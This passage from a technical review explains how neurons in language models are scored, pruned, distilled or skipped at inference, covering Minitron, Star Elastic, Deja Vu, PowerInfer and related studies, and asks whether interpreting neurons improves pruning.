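For parts of speech in BERT, stopping early left 2,304 features, and the other two steps reduced them to 300. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.9%. On several tasks, the procedure kept more than 97% of the performance with less than 10% of the features.

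The often-quoted 6.2-times speed-up came from the first step and is the average for XLNet on tasks that label each word, compared with 2.8 for BERT. On tasks that classify whole sentences, which need higher layers, the speed-ups were only 1.6 and 1.1. Selecting neurons made BERT's classifier about five times faster, but the classifier is a small part of the system.

Some sentence tasks needed as few as 10 neurons. However, the researchers had already fine-tuned the model on each task, so its last layers had probably computed the answer. A few neurons can be enough to represent that answer even if they aren't enough to compute it.

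### Pruning a model that generates text

Generative models need retraining after heavy pruning. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure that NVIDIA has used, with changes, for several generations of models. The resulting models are called Minitron.

The procedure starts by running 1,024 text samples through the model and giving each neuron a score. The researchers tried several ways of combining a neuron's values, and one of the best was

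scoreᵢ = √(Σ_b mᵢ(b)²)

where mᵢ(b) is the average absolute value of neuron i over the tokens of text b. If the averages in two texts are 0.3 and 0.4, the score is 0.5.

The formula matters most for neurons that respond to rare concepts. Suppose that, over 1,000 texts, neuron A averages 0.1 in every text, while neuron B averages 2 in ten texts and 0 in the rest. Their overall averages are 0.1 and 0.02, so pruning by simple average would remove B first. The formula gives them scores of about 3.2 and 6.3, so A would be removed first. In the experiments, though, simple averages worked almost as well as the formula.

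The score also ignores the output vector, so a neuron with large activations and a tiny output vector looks important. A neuron whose activation is 5 on every token gets a high score too, although a constant could replace it. As published, the formula uses the neuron's value before the activation function, which would give a high score to a neuron that ReLU always sets to zero.

The next step is to cut the lowest-scoring neurons out of the weight matrices. Muralidharan and colleagues also removed attention heads and coordinates of the residual stream. They made an 8-billion-parameter model from Nemotron-4 15B by reducing each layer from 24,576 to 16,384 neurons and the residual stream from 6,144 to 4,096 coordinates.

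The smaller model then learns from the original through distillation. At each token, training minimizes

loss = Σₖ p(k) log(p(k) / q(k))

where p(k) is the probability that the original model gives to token k, and q(k) is the smaller model's probability. In ordinary training, the model learns only that the next word was "cat". In distillation, it may also learn that "dog" was nearly as likely and "carburettor" was not, which is more information from the same text.

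An experiment with 4-billion-parameter models shows how much each step contributed. All the models had about the same training budget. Guessing would score 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| How the model was made | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, ordinary training | 24.4 | 46.2 |
| Pruned from 15B, ordinary training | 24.6 | 50.9 |
| Pruned from 15B, distillation | 37.8 | 51.0 |
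| Pruned from 8B, distillation | 42.5 | 52.0 |

With pruning alone, the model scored no better than chance on MMLU, but distillation raised its score well above that. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, most of the gain came from pruning. Shrinking the model in two stages, with retraining in between, also helped.

Performance immediately after pruning can be a misleading guide to performance after retraining. Removing only neurons and attention heads gave a lower distillation loss at first than also removing coordinates of the residual stream (5.07 compared with 6.33). After training on 1.8 billion tokens, it gave a higher loss (0.42 compared with 0.37). Recalculating the scores during pruning also seemed to help, but retraining removed the advantage. Retraining doesn't repair every bad choice, though, and a poor way of combining activations still gave a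 worse model after the same amount of training.

Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, applied the procedure to models whose original training data they didn't have. They adjusted the original model to their own data before using it as the teacher. The table combines their results with those for Nemotron-4.

| Original and pruned model | Neurons per layer | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
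|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4, 15B to 8B | 24,576 to 16,384 | 66.6 to 63.8 | 84.6 to 80.7 | 48.5 to 51.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 4.5B | 14,336 to 9,216 | 65.3 to 60.5 | 81.8 to 76.1 | 48.6 to 41.2 |
| Mistral NeMo, 12B to 8B | 14,336 to 11,520 | 69.0 to 69.5 | 85.2 to 83.0 | 56.4 to 58.5 |

Two of the pruned models scored higher than the originals on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The new training data probably helped, so the scores reflect the training after pruning as well as the pruning itself. They also don't isolate the effect of deleting neurons, because the pruning removed other parameters too. Of the roughly 3.5 billion parameters that Llama lost, about 2 billion belonged to deleted neurons, and most of the rest were removed by narrowing the residual stream.

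The pruned Llama ran 1.8 times as fast as the original. Deleting half of the layers instead gave a model with the same number of parameters that ran 2.7 times as fast, but it scored only 16.8% on GSM8K. The pruned Llama needed 94 billion training tokens, compared with 15 trillion for training the original from scratch.

### Newer versions of the procedure

*Minitron-SSM* (2025) extended the procedure to models that combine attention with Mamba layers, and reduced one from 8 to 4 billion parameters. NVIDIA then used it to shrink a 12-billion-parameter model so that it could handle 128,000 tokens on a single mid-range graphics processor. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports that removing parts of this model's Mamba memory severely reduced accuracy, so NVIDIA removed layers, MLP neurons and residual coordinates instead. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) applies the same approach to a Polish model.

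Each of these smaller models needed its own distillation run. *Nemotron Elastic* (2025) avoids this by training several sizes together, with the smaller models nested inside the larger ones. *Star Elastic* (Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to mixture-of-experts models. It ranks neurons by importance, and each smaller model uses only the highest-ranked ones. A small trained network sets how many neurons each layer keeps. Training a 30-billion-parameter model this way on 160 billion tokens produced versions with 23 billion and 12 billion parameters.

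According to Taghibakhshi and colleagues, these versions match or beat separately trained models of similar size. Unlike the table above, this comparison doesn't measure how much ability the smaller models lost relative to the 30-billion-parameter original. Nesting also lets a small version do the long reasoning and the full model write the answer. The best such combination had up to 16% higher accuracy and 1.9 times lower latency than the standard way of limiting the model's reasoning.

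Their score for a neuron still adds up absolute values and ignores its output vector, so it doesn't account for what the neuron adds to the residual stream. Their score for a whole expert does, because it is the average length of the expert's output, weighted by the router.

### Deleting only neurons

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, deleted MLP neurons and nothing else. They used Qwen2.5 models specialized for mathematics or code, and scored each neuron by how much more active it was on the model's own subject than on dialogue and questions about a text:

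Sᵢ = (μ_subject − μ_other) / σᵢ

μ_subject and μ_other are the neuron's average absolute activations on the two kinds of text, and σᵢ is its standard deviation over all of them. They removed the lowest-scoring neurons from every layer and then fine-tuned the models with LoRA. The table gives the percentage of problems solved before and after fine-tuning.

| Neurons removed | Mathematics, 7B | Code, 7B | Code, 1.5B |
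|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 85.4 | 62.8 |
| 10% | 92.2 / 92.6 | 79.3 / 82.3 | 45.1 / 50.6 |
| 20% | 85.7 / 88.3 | 65.9 / 78.1 | 32.9 / 44.5 |
| 35% | 57.9 / 73.8 | 43.3 / 68.3 | 6.7 / 31.1 |

Removing only 5% of the small model's neurons lowered its score by 15 points, so the share of neurons a model can do without depends heavily on its size and task. These losses are much larger than in the Minitron models, where Llama lost 36% of its neurons and about 5 points on MMLU. The tests differ, but so does the retraining. Siam and colleagues fine-tuned on about 7,000 examples, while the Minitron model trained on 94 billion tokens.

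Accuracy also didn't reflect all of the damage. With 30% of its neurons removed, the larger mathematics model still solved 69% of the problems, but on 99.7% of them it repeated itself or failed to stop. It often gave the right answer and then kept writing. Fine-tuning reduced these failures to 23%.

### Skipping neurons while the model runs

A neuron that is inactive on one token may be essential on the next, so a program can skip it temporarily and keep it in the model. *CoreInfer* (2024) cites a finding that about 80% of the neurons in OPT-30B are inactive during use, but a developer couldn't delete 80% of them because the inactive neurons differ from token to token. Only neurons that never activate, like the dead ones in OPT's early layers, can be deleted permanently without affecting the model's output.

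To save time, the program must identify the active neurons before computing them. *Deja Vu* (2023) adds small predictors that predict which neurons will be active in upcoming layers while the current one is still running. The processor then loads and multiplies only those neurons' weights. According to *CoreInfer*, the predictions are 93% accurate. *Deja Vu* reports more than halving the time per token compared with a fast standard program, without loss of quality.

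*PowerInfer* (2023) relies on some neurons being active much more often than others. In one MLP block, 43% of the neurons accounted for 80% of all activations, and only about 10% were active at any one step. The system keeps the frequently active neurons on the graphics processor and leaves the rest to the main processor, so it can run a model that is too large for a home graphics card.

*CoreInfer* criticizes both systems for assuming that activation patterns must be recomputed for every token. It observes that texts with similar meanings activate similar neurons, which suggests that a program could choose the neurons from the input before generating anything. This is one of the few efficiency methods that use meaning, though it relies on the meaning of the text and doesn't require knowing what any neuron represents.

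The savings shrink when a server handles many texts at once. If each text uses a random 10% of the neurons, 32 texts together use 1 − 0.9³² ≈ 97% of them. The real figure would be lower because texts share the frequently active neurons, but much of the savings would still disappear.

A more basic problem is that skipping neurons only approximates the model's result when the model uses a newer activation function. In OPT, which uses ReLU, an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero, so skipping it changes nothing. Llama's gate uses SiLU, which turns −2 into −0.24 and −5 into −0.03, and this value is then multiplied by a second factor that can make it much larger. Someone therefore has to decide how small an activation must be before the program skips the neuron.

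Small errors can also add up. If a program skips 10,000 neurons that would each have added a vector of length 0.01 in a random direction, the total error has length about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. The program can reduce this risk by computing every gate first and skipping a neuron's other two lists of weights only where the gate is near zero. But if it skips 80% of the neurons this way, it skips only 53% of the MLP weights.

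Many current models get similar savings from their architecture. The 30-billion-parameter model that Taghibakhshi and colleagues used is a mixture of experts with only 3.6 billion parameters active per token. Its router selects whole experts, whose weights lie together in memory. The model learns to work with the selected experts during training, so no one has to find silent neurons afterwards.

### Adapting a model to a new subject

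A translation model trained on news may become worse at news when developers fine-tune it on medical texts. This is catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because fine-tuning overwrites weights that the old subject still needs. Gu and colleagues (2021), in *Pruning-then-Expanding Model for Domain Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation*, use importance scores to protect these weights. Sajjad and colleagues describe three steps:

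1. Rank the neurons by their importance for general text.
2. Remove the unimportant ones, and retrain the smaller model by distillation from the original.
3. Restore the model to its original size, and fine-tune only the restored neurons on the new subject while the others stay fixed.

The smaller model from step 2 stays intact inside the final one, so a developer could recover it by removing the restored neurons again. The full model may still translate general text badly, because the restored neurons also add their outputs when the input is, for example, a news article. This could disrupt a translation that the fixed neurons alone would have produced correctly.

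Yin and colleagues also try to limit forgetting when they fine-tune Llama on programming languages, but their strategy is almost the opposite of Gu and colleagues'. They train the parts of the model that contain the neurons most closely tied to the new language, whereas Gu and colleagues train the neurons that matter least for the old subject. It would be useful to test both methods on the same model.

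Training only selected neurons can also reduce memory use. In Llama 3.1 8B, 1% of the neurons have about 56 million weights, or 0.7% of the model, and the training algorithm needs to store extra numbers for updating only these weights. Training the same number of random neurons would save just as much memory, so the saving is not evidence that the selection was good.

### Does it help to know what a neuron means?

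The Minitron scores depend only on how active a neuron is. A neuron that detects French would get the same score as an equally active neuron that responds to an arbitrary mixture of inputs. Interpretation would be useful for pruning if a score based on concepts led to a better model of the same size.

The ablation experiment in Dalvi and colleagues' 2018 study comes closest to a direct comparison. Removing the top neurons in a general ranking of importance did more harm than removing those tied to linguistic properties. According to Sajjad and colleagues, neurons for word position, conjunctions and punctuation dominated the general ranking. A developer who protected the neurons for nouns and verb forms might therefore have deleted more important ones. But the researchers did not retrain the models. They also used concepts of interest to linguists, and a different list might have done better.

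Siam and colleagues' score uses a little information about meaning, since it depends on whether a neuron activates more on the model's own subject than on other text. Removing neurons by this score consistently beat removing them at random, and deleting the 10% with the highest scores made performance collapse completely. However, any sensible measure of importance should beat random removal, including a neuron's average activation on mathematics problems with no comparison to other text. To find out whether that comparison improves the results, researchers would have to remove equal numbers of neurons by each score and retrain the two models in the same way.

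Knowing what neurons do is more clearly useful for removing a particular ability. Siam and colleagues cite Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), who disabled selected neurons to make a model worse at targeted skills without changing its architecture. A general importance score can't identify which neurons to disable, because it doesn't distinguish a neuron for one skill from an equally active neuron for another.

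Interpretation may also help detect damage after pruning. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, used a well-studied circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2. Given text such as "After Anna and Ben arrived, Ben handed the keys to", the circuit makes the model continue with "Anna". The researchers removed neurons or attention heads without retraining, then compared the model's scores for the two names.

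Removing 30% of the neurons by weight size reduced accuracy from 94.8% to 17.7%. Guessing between the names would give 50%, so the model systematically preferred the wrong one. All 26 heads remained, but one that normally copies the right name now put 60% of its attention on the wrong name and 12% on the right one. The model's perplexity on simple stories was 75. Removing 30% of the attention heads at random instead gave a perplexity of 140 but an accuracy of 36%, so the model with the worse perplexity was more accurate.

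A developer would almost certainly have noticed the problem, since the original model's perplexity was 11.5. It is unclear why the circuit reversed. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute this to removing the largest neurons, but they write in their method section that they removed those with the smallest input weights. They chose these neurons from the whole model but the randomly removed ones layer by layer, so the damage may have come from removing too many neurons from a few layers. Retraining might also have repaired the circuit.

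Other work has checked which learned features survive pruning. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) finds that existing sparse autoencoders work better on models pruned with Wanda than on models pruned by magnitude. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that Wanda preserves up to 3.7 times as many features as magnitude pruning, and that rare features survive more often than common ones. It therefore recommends checking how often a safety-relevant feature is active before pruning a model. Both studies removed individual weights scattered through the model. Removing whole neurons with low average activation could instead lose rare features more often than common ones, because a neuron that seldom fires has a low average even if it is important when it does.
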